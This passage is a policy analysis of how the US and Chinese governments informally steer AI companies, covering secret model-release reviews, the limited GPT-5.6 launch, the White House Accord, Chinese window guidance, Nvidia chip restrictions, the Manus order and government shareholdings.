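Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers may therefore face fewer obstacles, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials, although a voluntary American review could hardly have covered Alibaba or DeepSeek.

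Groups that seldom agree have objected to the secrecy. Twenty-seven organisations, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity, joined Americans for Responsible Innovation in signing its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accept that officials may have to withhold some details, but want the framework's standards, requirements and structure published. They also warn that rules known only to the largest developers could help those developers keep out competitors.

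Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, has sued the government for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the unknowns still included which models the framework covers, who has access to the document and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

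### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government had asked a company to hold back a model before the framework existed. On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said the government had requested this and that it had told officials about the partners' participation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as the point when government approval of releases became a practice.

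Accounts differ on how much the officials controlled. According to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*, the White House wanted to limit the model to government-approved users. OpenAI wrote only that the government knew who was taking part. If officials could remove names from OpenAI's list, they were deciding who could buy a private company's product, whereas OpenAI still chose its own customers if it only shared the list with them.

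A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases, according to *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Reporter.gr's Greek account of a CNBC story. The official said that companies still decide when and how widely to launch. The denial is right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. It is harder to reconcile with what happened, because OpenAI gave up a launch it had planned and opened the model widely only after officials agreed.

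Under the order, officials would help choose early partners but had no say over when the partner stage ended. For GPT-5.6, that stage lasted 12 days. If a full 30-day review had come first, the public would have waited 42 days.

### The White House Accord

In September, when some AI executives and lawmakers called for slower development, Trump declared that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the two-page text. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

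- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

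The accord carries no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own until the signatories agree on standards.

Some deadlines followed on 3 December, when the companies met members of the administration's AI task force. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee "will aim" to have met.

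By the standards that Wang and colleagues proposed, the accord improves on the 2023 commitments because it is more precise, at least now that it includes dates. An outsider should be able to find out whether OpenAI has hired an auditor by December 31. The auditor's findings may stay private, because the reports go to the company's own board. The accord also repeats a weakness of the 2023 commitments by asking the same of companies in different businesses. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as Anthropic.

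### A request to pause research

In early December 2026 Axios reported that the administration had asked AI companies to pause research on mathematics that could help break encryption, before there was any product to release. interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* reproduces the account. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on this research. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results. It is unclear whether all the companies paused the work.

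HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request that the two companies continue the research only in small teams that coordinated with the NSA. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger.

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Their response fits the narrower request better than the wider one, but outsiders can't tell whether the companies accepted the narrower request or quietly declined the wider one.

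Executive Order 14409 offers a review of models, so it gave officials no procedure for asking a laboratory to stop a line of mathematical research. Such a request is also the best example of why a government might want to ask in secret, because a published order to stop work on a particular weakness would reveal to every foreign intelligence service that the weakness exists, and perhaps where to look for it.

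### Is it licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that one emerged from the sequence of the review, the controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI's limited launch and the approval that ended it. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whose politics are quite different, also speaks of a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

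VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likewise compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. According to the copy that interstice posted, the agency has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If so, officials have already both granted and refused permission, as a licensing authority does. So far, this claim rests on one journalist's account of private conversations.

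The GPT-5.6 launch fits the definition of de facto licensing, since OpenAI waited for an approval that no law required. It is less certain that every leading developer now has to do the same. A developer that released a covered model over officials' objections and faced no consequences would be good evidence against that claim, but no such case seems to be public.

Defenders of an informal process can argue that it is faster than legislation. Officials finished the framework two months after Trump signed the order, while federal AI bills have spent months in Congress. The government also has reasons to keep its test of cyber abilities secret. If it published the test, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign agencies would learn which abilities American officials fear most.

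Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in May, when the order seemed dead, that a mild, settled process was worth having despite its drawbacks. Without one, they wrote, officials would still want early access to powerful models and would get it through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. After a serious AI-led attack, a frightened government would improvise much harsher measures. Events in June partly support their argument, because officials restricted both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before they had a framework.

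De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable and that some of the technical detail should stay classified. In response to the case for secrecy, she cites export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules but kept its methods of assessment secret. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review and keep the test itself secret. This seems right, because a test is useless once its questions are known, but hiding how long a review can last or how a company qualifies for early access does little for security.

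### When a request becomes unlawful coercion

The Constitution lets officials argue with a company, criticise it and ask it for favours. But the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars them from using threats to make one private party suppress another's speech. Three Supreme Court cases set out most of the law.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission reminded the distributor that it recommended prosecutions, and a police officer visited to ask what he had done about the list. He stopped selling the books, and the publishers sued and won. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied that precedent to a regulator with direct power over the companies she addressed.

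*Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, limits who can bring such a case. Two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether the pressure was coercive. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had begun doing so before officials contacted them, so the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused their harm or that an order against officials would prevent future harm.

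The four factors that appeals courts use give a mixed answer on GPT-5.6.

| Factor | What is publicly known | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | OpenAI describes a request made during regular contact with officials | Persuasion |
| Regulatory authority | The order gave none over releases, but the White House directs the Commerce Department, which had just restricted Anthropic's models | Coercion |
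| Whether the company perceived a threat | Altman was openly disappointed but did not say he feared a penalty | Unclear |
| Mention of consequences | No public evidence that anyone mentioned any | Persuasion |

Officials worded their request mildly, but they had imposed controls on a competitor 14 days earlier, so a judge could find it plausible that OpenAI reasonably took the request as a threat. To win at trial, the company would probably need the messages or testimony from people on the calls.

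Even a proven threat might not be enough, because all three precedents concern speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, that the First Amendment protects source code. It is less clear whether the amendment also protects access to a finished AI model. Officials would be in a much weaker position if they delayed a model because they disliked its political answers. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly make political demands as a condition of release.

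OpenAI also had little reason to sue. The restriction lasted 12 days, less time than most lawsuits take to reach a first hearing, and the company has to deal with the same officials over its next model. Fenwick notes that the federal government is a significant customer of many developers like OpenAI.

A government request can have the effect of an order without any court ruling on it. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 and could not get it would have better evidence than the users in *Murthy*, because OpenAI said publicly that it had planned a wider launch and changed its plan at the government's request. But the business would still have to show that the restriction violated its own rights and, after 8 July, persuade a judge that the same thing was likely to happen again.

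### Signs that guidance is failing

Courts seldom examine such requests, so outsiders have to judge them by how officials handle them. Outsiders can spot most of the warning signs without access to classified material.

- No published criteria. A developer should be able to predict before it finishes training whether officials will want to review the model. Under the 2026 framework it may have to ask the NSA, and a company outside the August briefing may not even know how the process works.
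- No end date. De Mooy proposes a maximum period after which the developer may release the model by default. Officials who wanted more time would have to name a legal power and give their reasons. GPT-5.6 had no announced end date, so OpenAI could not tell its customers when they would get it.
- Favoured customers. By August about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them. A bank on the list can find and repair its software's weaknesses before a competitor has seen the model. The Center for American Progress imagines worse: one political party could get a new model before an election while the other waits, or a president could delay a developer that competes with a company in which his family has invested.
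- No reasons and no appeal. A developer that receives only a telephone call cannot correct a mistake in the test results. Written reasons, with the secret parts removed, would let it answer them and take the dispute to another authority.
- No record of outcomes. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models. De Mooy suggests yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. If such figures showed that developers sometimes released models against official advice and suffered no penalty, the claim that the process is voluntary would be much easier to believe.

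## Steering and instructing AI companies in China

Chinese officials also get much of what they want from AI companies by asking, but refusing them is riskier than refusing the White House. Their methods range from national plans, which set goals for everyone, to orders that undo a single company's sale. Beijing publishes its plans and some of its orders. Most of what happens between these is known only from unnamed sources who spoke to foreign reporters, so the evidence for it is weaker.

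### Plans and the AI Plus programme

The five-year plan is the broadest of these methods. The Communist Party's leaders propose its priorities, the State Council drafts it and the national legislature approves it. The fifteenth plan covers 2026 to 2030. In August 2025 the State Council published AI Plus, a separate programme for spreading AI through industry, services, science and government. Its targets are more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

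Companies can legally ignore the plans, which influence them mainly through money and through bodies that the state already controls. According to The Cairo Review, the fifteenth plan covers government purchases of computing services, compute leasing, and model evaluation. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned enterprises has also pushed them to invest in compute and support AI Plus projects. A laboratory that doesn't follow the plans may miss out on that compute and those projects.

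Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, trace how national goals reach companies. The top leaders set a direction, the State Council turns it into targets, and provinces and cities offer subsidies, tax breaks and grants to firms that help meet them. Local governments rely mostly on these incentives and seldom punish companies that don't follow national goals. This is guidance, since companies can decline the incentives.

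### Window guidance and regulatory talks

Window guidance is an informal instruction that officials give by telephone, at a meeting or in an unpublished notice. The term comes from central banking, where officials used to tell banks privately how much to lend. Any ministry or local regulator can give window guidance. Officials often cite no law and name no penalty, so the company has to guess what would happen if it refused.

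A regulatory talk (*yuetan*) is more formal. An agency summons a company's managers, tells them what is wrong and usually expects them to correct it. In 2015, the internet regulator, the CAC, wrote rules for such talks with online news providers. According to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services*, officials can use the talk to give a warning, point out problems or order a correction, so one meeting can contain both advice and an order. A company that doesn't correct the problem risks a formal investigation and penalties under whatever law the agency enforces.

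Agencies often announce their talks with a company, which puts pressure on it because its customers and investors find out. Agencies can also hold talks jointly, which makes it hard for a company to play one regulator off against another. Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation and other departments held talks* records that on 13 May 2025 five bodies, including a department of the Party, called in JD.com, Meituan and Ele.me over how they competed in food delivery.

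### Party organisations inside companies

The Party also has members on the staff of most large private companies. In September 2000 its Central Organisation Department told private firms with at least three Party members to form a cell. Ma (2024), in *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*, studied these cells at the 100 largest internet firms of 2020. Local Party committees for the internet sector promote the cells and receive their reports. Firms that don't form a cell have rarely been punished, particularly if they are too small to attract attention.

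An official account from 2021 claimed that cells covered all 722 internet firms that the cyberspace authorities considered important. A cell has no formal power over management, but it has several ways to influence a firm:

- It can recommend Party members for important managerial and technical jobs.
- Its secretary may attend the firm's important meetings.
- It tells the local Party committee about employees' complaints and opinions, and about plans such as new investments.

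In return for having a Party cell, a firm can follow a simpler procedure for bank loans, and the cell's secretary can take problems such as unfair competition to officials who might solve them. But good relations with the Party protect a company only in small matters. Alibaba set up its first Party branch in 2000 and had 3,300 Party members by 2018, but SAMR still fined it in 2021.

Ma's evidence is about internet companies and mostly predates the current AI laboratories. It shows that the Party can learn what is happening inside a firm and put people forward for jobs, but not that a Party cell has ever decided what model a laboratory trains.

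### Pressure over Nvidia's chips

The dispute over Nvidia's chips shows how officials combine these methods. In July 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip with reduced performance. On 31 July the CAC summoned the company. According to Xinhua's official account, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged security risks and submit supporting documents. The notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited three laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information and mentioned American lawmakers' proposal to put location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors.

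Chinese authorities then issued window guidance. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports, citing unnamed sources, that over several weeks authorities sent notices to a range of firms discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work. Sales of the chip stopped even though no public rule banned it.

Chinese officials used stronger language about the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20. President Trump approved its export to China in December 2025 in return for 25 per cent of each sale. The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted* reports what unnamed sources told Reuters the following month. The sources said that customs officials had told their agents the chip could not enter China, and that on 13 January the government summoned technology companies and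 told them not to buy it unless necessary. The officials gave no reasons and didn't say how long the restrictions would last. One source called it "basically a ban for now". Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of the chips at about $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total.

Six months later Beijing relented a little. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy a limited number if they said how many they wanted and why. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, citing the Financial Times' unnamed sources, says each purchase also needs approval from the planning commission, the NDRC. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Their American licences allowed up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to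 keep most of the rest in Hong Kong.

That condition came close to a refusal. A server with eight H200s uses about 10 kilowatts, so one company's 100,000 chips would need 12,500 servers and 125 megawatts. That is more than a fifth of the capacity of all 47 data centres in Hong Kong, which together have about 581 megawatts. The 500,000 chips that Nvidia had in stock would need 625 megawatts, more than all those data centres have. A new cluster of data centres in the city won't open until 2029.

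Officials wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so that Huawei and others would have customers, but this was hard to reconcile with giving developers the chips they needed. Goel notes in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that most Chinese developers still need Nvidia's chips for training, even if they increasingly run finished models on domestic ones. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw the easing as a temporary remedy for the shortage of training compute, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

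Chinese authorities officially announced only the summons of Nvidia. The accounts of the notices, the customs instruction, the January meetings and the limits on each purchase all come from unnamed people, though several news organisations reported them separately and the collapse in sales supports them. The pressure began as guidance and, if the reports are right, had become a licensing system without a published rule by August 2026.

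### Permission to travel

China has long limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. The limits on AI staff at private companies grew in stages.

In 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but didn't forbid it. Some engineers also had to report their travel plans. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, citing unnamed people, reports that by May 2026 a number of founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. The same people said officials choose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, not simply their rank or employer. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not comment.

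Official rules came later. Investment rules in force since 1 July restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. New State Council provisions on exit and entry took effect on 15 September. They allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to the New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The new grounds include certain breaches of export-control and technology rules, according to Zhou's *China's new exit and entry regulation* (2026).

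Two weeks later, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed permission to travel abroad, even for a short holiday. The sources expect the list to grow, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026). It is unclear how many families this affects.

The informal travel restrictions therefore began at least four months before their legal basis was published, and they may still go further than the law. The September provisions cover people who endanger security or have broken rules. An engineer's daughter who wants to visit Thailand has done neither, but she might still be stopped at the airport.

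### The order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out long tasks such as writing research reports and making slide presentations. According to Mint's *China Bans Meta’s Acquisition of Manus on National Security Grounds*, engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in China in 2022, built the early versions. In May 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and the company then moved to Singapore. Meta bought it in December for more than $2 billion.

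| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Manus closes its Chinese offices | Press reports; unnamed people say it sought no approval for the move |
| 29 December 2025 | Meta announces the purchase | Company announcement |
| January 2026 | The commerce ministry says it will investigate | Official |
| March 2026 | The NDRC questions two founders, who then cannot leave China | Unnamed sources |
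| 27 April 2026 | The NDRC's security-review office prohibits the investment and requires the parties to withdraw the deal | Official |
| June 2026 | Meta cuts its data and staff links with Manus | Press reports |
| August 2026 | Former investors and managers prepare to buy Manus back for about $2 billion | Unnamed sources |
| 1 September 2026 | Manus resumes independent operations | Company announcement |

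The official order was very short. Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* quotes its key sentence, which referred to "laws and regulations" and didn't name Meta. Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione* notes that the commission published no detailed explanation. Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law, but it had little chance to argue this in court because China's Foreign Investment Law makes security-review decisions final.

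China's claim to authority over a Singaporean company was also open to dispute. Officials relied on the original Beijing company, which Manus had not finished closing. A partner at the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun believes regulators may now consider where a company's technology began, where its main research took place, its founders' nationality and where its data went, as well as where it is registered.

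People with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that the commission had summoned Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, asked them about breaches of foreign-investment rules, and then told them not to leave China. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) notes that both men lived in Singapore. Their presence in China probably helped Beijing more than any legal argument, because Meta had bought Manus partly for its people.

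After China ordered Meta to undo its $2bn purchase of Manus, Meta fully severed its operational and data-sharing ties with the company within seven weeks (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). The order had more effect than a person briefed on the decision had expected in April. *China blocks Meta's $2bn purchase of AI group Manus* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that this person thought it was mainly a warning to others, because a completed deal is so hard to undo. Manus later told its users that it had to delete some of the data created since the sale, and gave them until 23 August to download a copy.

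RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* reports the terms of the buy-back, citing the Financial Times' unnamed sources. Tencent would become the largest shareholder with a minority stake, Benchmark would not take part, and Manus would keep operating from Singapore. Beijing planned to lift the founders' exit bans once the parties had cancelled the sale. On 1 September Manus confirmed that its founding team would stay in charge, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

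This was direction rather than appropriation, because the state took no shares and the buyers were private. Manus had reported annual recurring revenue of $100 million shortly before Meta bought it, and by August the figure was above $300 million. If the reported price is right, Meta gave up any gain from that growth by selling the business for roughly what it had paid.

### Why advice is hard to tell from an order

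The NDRC helps write the national plans, approves purchases of Nvidia chips and reviews foreign investments. The CAC registers AI models, summons companies and fines them. In many cities the head of the local cyberspace office also leads the Party committee that oversees Party cells in internet firms. When one of these bodies advises a company, the company has to consider the other decisions the same officials will make about it.

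In an invented example, officials advise a company to use domestic chips, which would slow its work and cost it $50 million, but they make no threat. The same officials will soon decide on another application, worth $100 million to the company. If ignoring the advice lowers the chance of approval by 20 percentage points, it costs the company $20 million on average (0.2 × $100 million), so the company would lose less by ignoring the advice than by following it. If the officials will decide on three such applications (say, for a data centre, a new model and a foreign investor), ignoring the advice costs $60 million on average, and the company would lose less by complying.

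Courts do little to separate the two. A telephone call leaves no formal decision to challenge, and a company that sued would soon need the same agency's approval again. Ma adds that firms have no legal way to hold Party bodies to account. The absence of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that companies agree with what officials tell them.

Observers can still make a reasonable guess about whether an instruction is guidance or direction. If some companies ignore it and nothing happens to them, it was guidance. The 2025 advice against visiting the United States may have been guidance. If customs officers stop goods or border guards stop travellers to enforce it, the instruction is direction, whatever officials call it.

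### Are Chinese AI companies already state-run?

Cheng and Lim dispute the view, held by many people in Washington, that the Chinese state controls the country's AI companies. They find that the companies Beijing relies on for AI are mostly private, that the state usually holds only a minority stake if it invests at all, and that founders often still lead management. Companies also help shape the rules, and contracts and regulations restrict how they can use the state's data. However, the travel limits and the Manus order seem to support the Washington view.

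Their evidence has limits, which they partly acknowledge. They worked from public documents, which can't show every channel of influence, and finished in 2025, before the travel approvals and the Manus order. Their case studies cover established companies such as Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek, so they are weaker evidence about young laboratories like DeepSeek and Moonshot.

A fairer test is to ask who has the final say on a laboratory's main decisions.

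| Decision | Who usually has the final say |
|---|---|
| What to research and train | The company, within the compute it can get |
| When to release a model to the Chinese public | In effect, the regulator |
| Whether to buy Nvidia's chips | Reportedly the NDRC |
| Whom to hire and promote | The company, though a Party cell can recommend people |
| Whether leading staff can go abroad | Reportedly the authorities |
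| Whether to sell the company to foreigners | The NDRC and other regulators |

The state controls what crosses the border (chips, people and ownership) and what reaches the public, but the companies run their own research and business, so on this evidence "state-run" is the wrong description. Their behaviour also suggests that they have their own aims. Firms ordered $54 billion of American chips while officials were promoting Chinese ones, and Manus left the country without asking.

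An article in The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can steer the laboratories without owning them, and that a takeover could drive away their best researchers. A takeover could also slow the work of companies that depend on quick product cycles and open contact with other researchers, even if the state gave them plenty of compute. Even in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, Beijing would probably try tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and direct instructions before seizing a company, according to the article.

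This argument is plausible but untested, because Beijing has not seized a leading AI laboratory. The travel limits also weaken it, since Beijing has less reason to hold back if the best researchers can't leave the country. Researchers could still resign, work less hard or choose another field, and a ministry can't force them to produce good ideas. But fear of emigration restrains Beijing less in late 2026 than it did two years earlier.

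### How steering fails

Agencies can work against each other. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2022) describes Chinese regulators as parochial, meaning that each pursues its own task. Several of them, including the NDRC, the commerce ministry and the competition regulator, examined the Manus sale using tools that ranged from export controls to merger rules, and they reached the same result. Chip policy was less consistent. In the same month that customs officials reportedly blocked the H200, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent received approval for more than 400,000 of the chips, but by August only about 20,000 were known to have been delivered. Outsiders can't tell whether agencies disagreed or the leadership changed its mind, but either would make it harder for a company to plan a training run.

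Officials also overcorrect. Zhang attributes the swings in Chinese policy to a system in which a few top leaders hold the power but chronically lack information. She also finds that firms are pliant, which probably makes this worse, since leaders will learn late that a policy does harm if no company dares to tell them. The H200 restrictions may be an example. Beijing kept the chips out for months, then let some in because its own laboratories needed them for training. Extending the travel approval requirement from engineers to their children could be another, though any harm will take longer to appear.

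Some companies comply only on paper. According to official figures, senior managers were also the Party secretaries in 76.7 per cent of the important internet firms. This could mean that the Party's influence has reached top management, or that companies have put people they trust in charge of their Party cells. Before Xi Jinping took power, such managers often repeated leaders' speeches but still put profit first. Ma thinks this has since changed, but she also describes firms that hold joint "party-building" events whose real purpose is networking. The events make the cells look active to their superiors and give the firms useful contacts.

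The last failure is that people and companies leave. The Straits Times says the travel limits may force ambitious engineers to choose between staying at home and going abroad earlier in their careers. A 24-year-old engineer who isn't yet important enough to be restricted has a reason to leave now. Chinese researchers already working in America have a new reason to stay, since they might need permission to leave China again if they return.

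Officials feared that other companies would copy Manus, and the order will probably discourage firms that have already done their research in China from moving to Singapore and selling to an American buyer. Beijing is also considering adding AI agents to its export-control list, according to RTP. Neither measure would stop founders from leaving before they have built anything. If more founders do so, Beijing will have protected existing technology but lost some that might later have been developed in China.

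## Gaining influence through shares, subsidies and purchases

Both governments also pay for influence over technology companies, by buying shares, giving subsidies or becoming customers.

### What the money buys

A government can get five things in return for its money:

- Income. Shares can pay dividends and rise in value. A government can also take part of a company's revenue without owning any of it.
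- Information. A director sees plans, budgets and risks before the public does.
- Votes. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but a small stake counts for little unless the other owners disagree among themselves.
- A veto. A special share or contract can let the state block certain decisions whatever the other owners want.
- Goodwill. A company that hopes for another grant or order has a reason to please the officials who award it.

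Goodwill is the least reliable of these, as the Pentagon found in its contract dispute with Anthropic.

### The Chinese state as investor, regulator and buyer

Cheng and Lim argue that the Chinese state seldom controls AI companies. They base this view on 15 firms that the science ministry named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. The ministry gave each firm a field to lead, such as self-driving cars for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. Cheng and Lim looked up the state's shareholding in each firm as of 16 December 2024, using annual reports, company websites and government announcements. They also read company charters and government contracts, and interviewed a few people in the industry.

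On average, the state held 6.17 per cent of each of the ministry's 15 champions, and it held no shares in ten of them. It held 41.6 per cent of Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras. Without Hikvision, the average falls to 3.6 per cent. The paper's text mentions state shareholdings in only three firms, but its table lists five. Either count supports the main finding that the state usually holds a minority stake or none. But the ministry chose its champions before ChatGPT existed, so the list leaves out younger laboratories such as DeepSeek.

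A minority holding can still bring a seat on the board. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, owned about 12 per cent of the speech-recognition firm iFlytek in 2021. It nominates a director, who sits on a strategy committee that iFlytek created as part of the deal. In return, China Mobile agreed not to buy more shares without the controlling shareholders' consent. At the insurer Ping An, the chairman of a Shenzhen state company that holds 5.29 per cent sits on the board and on the committee that advises on strategy and large investments. Ping An reported that it adopted all of that committee's suggestions in 2024. This may show that the committee has influence, or that it avoids suggestions management would reject.

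Where the state owns no shares in a company, it often has ties to the founder. Pony Ma of Tencent, for example, submitted more than 50 proposals as a member of the national legislature, some of them about his own industry. Such positions also give companies influence over the state.

The Chinese state often regulates through payments, especially at the local level. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year for research and training of AI models, and Guizhou province attracts data centres with cheap electricity and land. Officials also relax rules for companies they want to attract, because their careers depend partly on such projects. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis, although no national law settled who was liable for an accident. Baidu had more than 400 of them by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian. Competition between cities has also produced duplicate AI parks with underused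 buildings.

When the state buys from companies, it gives them money and detailed requirements. Other researchers had found that Chinese AI firms innovated more after winning police contracts, and thought access to surveillance data was the main reason. Cheng and Lim doubt that explanation and think firms innovate because the customer pays for products made to its requirements. They cite a railway police contract that required the facial-recognition firm Yitu to hand over the source code it had written and delete the police data from its systems. They also cite Huawei's contract for Sichuan's government cloud, which set a penalty of 30 per cent of the contract's value if Huawei breached its data-security duties. Two contracts are weak evidence against a statistical pattern, and they accept that firms may also get data informally.

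Depending on government orders is risky for a company. SenseTime's revenue fell by 10.6 per cent in 2023, partly because it earned less from "smart city" projects and public customers had not paid their bills.

China has since created larger investment funds. In January 2025 state investors set up a 60 billion yuan fund for the AI industry, and in March the government announced a venture fund meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. The same month, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu. It is unclear what rights these investors got in return, so the younger laboratories may not follow the pattern that Cheng and Lim found.

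### How a golden share works

A golden share gives its holder rights out of proportion to the size of the stake. The Communist Party proposed such shares in 2013 for state media companies, and Chinese state bodies later bought them in private internet firms. The typical holding is about 1 per cent and carries a veto over matters such as investments and top appointments. A fund controlled by the CAC, the internet regulator, has taken small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. In 2021 a state-owned company bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors.

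Chinese companies seldom publish the full terms, so U.S. Steel is a better case for studying the clauses. In June 2025 the US government received one share in the company as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy it. These are the main terms:

1. The share pays no dividend, so the government gets control without income.
2. The government appoints one independent director, who gives it information and a voice on the board.
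3. The company needs written consent to cut or delay promised investments, change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, reincorporate abroad, or move production or jobs out of the country.
4. It also needs consent to close its American plants before certain dates.
5. President Trump or a person he chooses gives the consent while he is in office. After that, the Treasury and Commerce departments do.

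In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but keep paying the roughly 800 workers, and it could argue that this was not a closure. The administration objected, and the company dropped the plan. A veto can therefore block more than its wording covers, because a company that needs officials' approval for many decisions has little reason to dispute one clause.

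A golden share in an AI developer could give the government a veto over the sale of the company, the transfer of model weights abroad or the release of a new model. The government would have to decide how long it can take to answer, when the veto expires and who can review a refusal. If the company's charter leaves these questions open, officials can delay a release indefinitely without refusing it.

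There is little evidence about the effects of golden shares. Cheng and Lim think that firms with a state director adjust to political expectations without waiting for instructions. This is plausible, but they did not compare firms before and after the state bought shares. ByteDance would have good reason to listen to the CAC even if no state body owned any of its shares, because the CAC can suspend its apps.

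### How subsidies became a stake in Intel

News reports value the US government's investment in Intel at either $8.9 billion or $11.1 billion. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion in grants for chip factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022. It was still waiting for another $5.7 billion, and for $3.2 billion from a programme for military chips. The government exchanged the unpaid money for new shares:

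$5.7 billion + $3.2 billion = $8.9 billion, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each.

The $11.1 billion figure for total public support combines the $8.9 billion price of the shares with the $2.2 billion Intel had already received.

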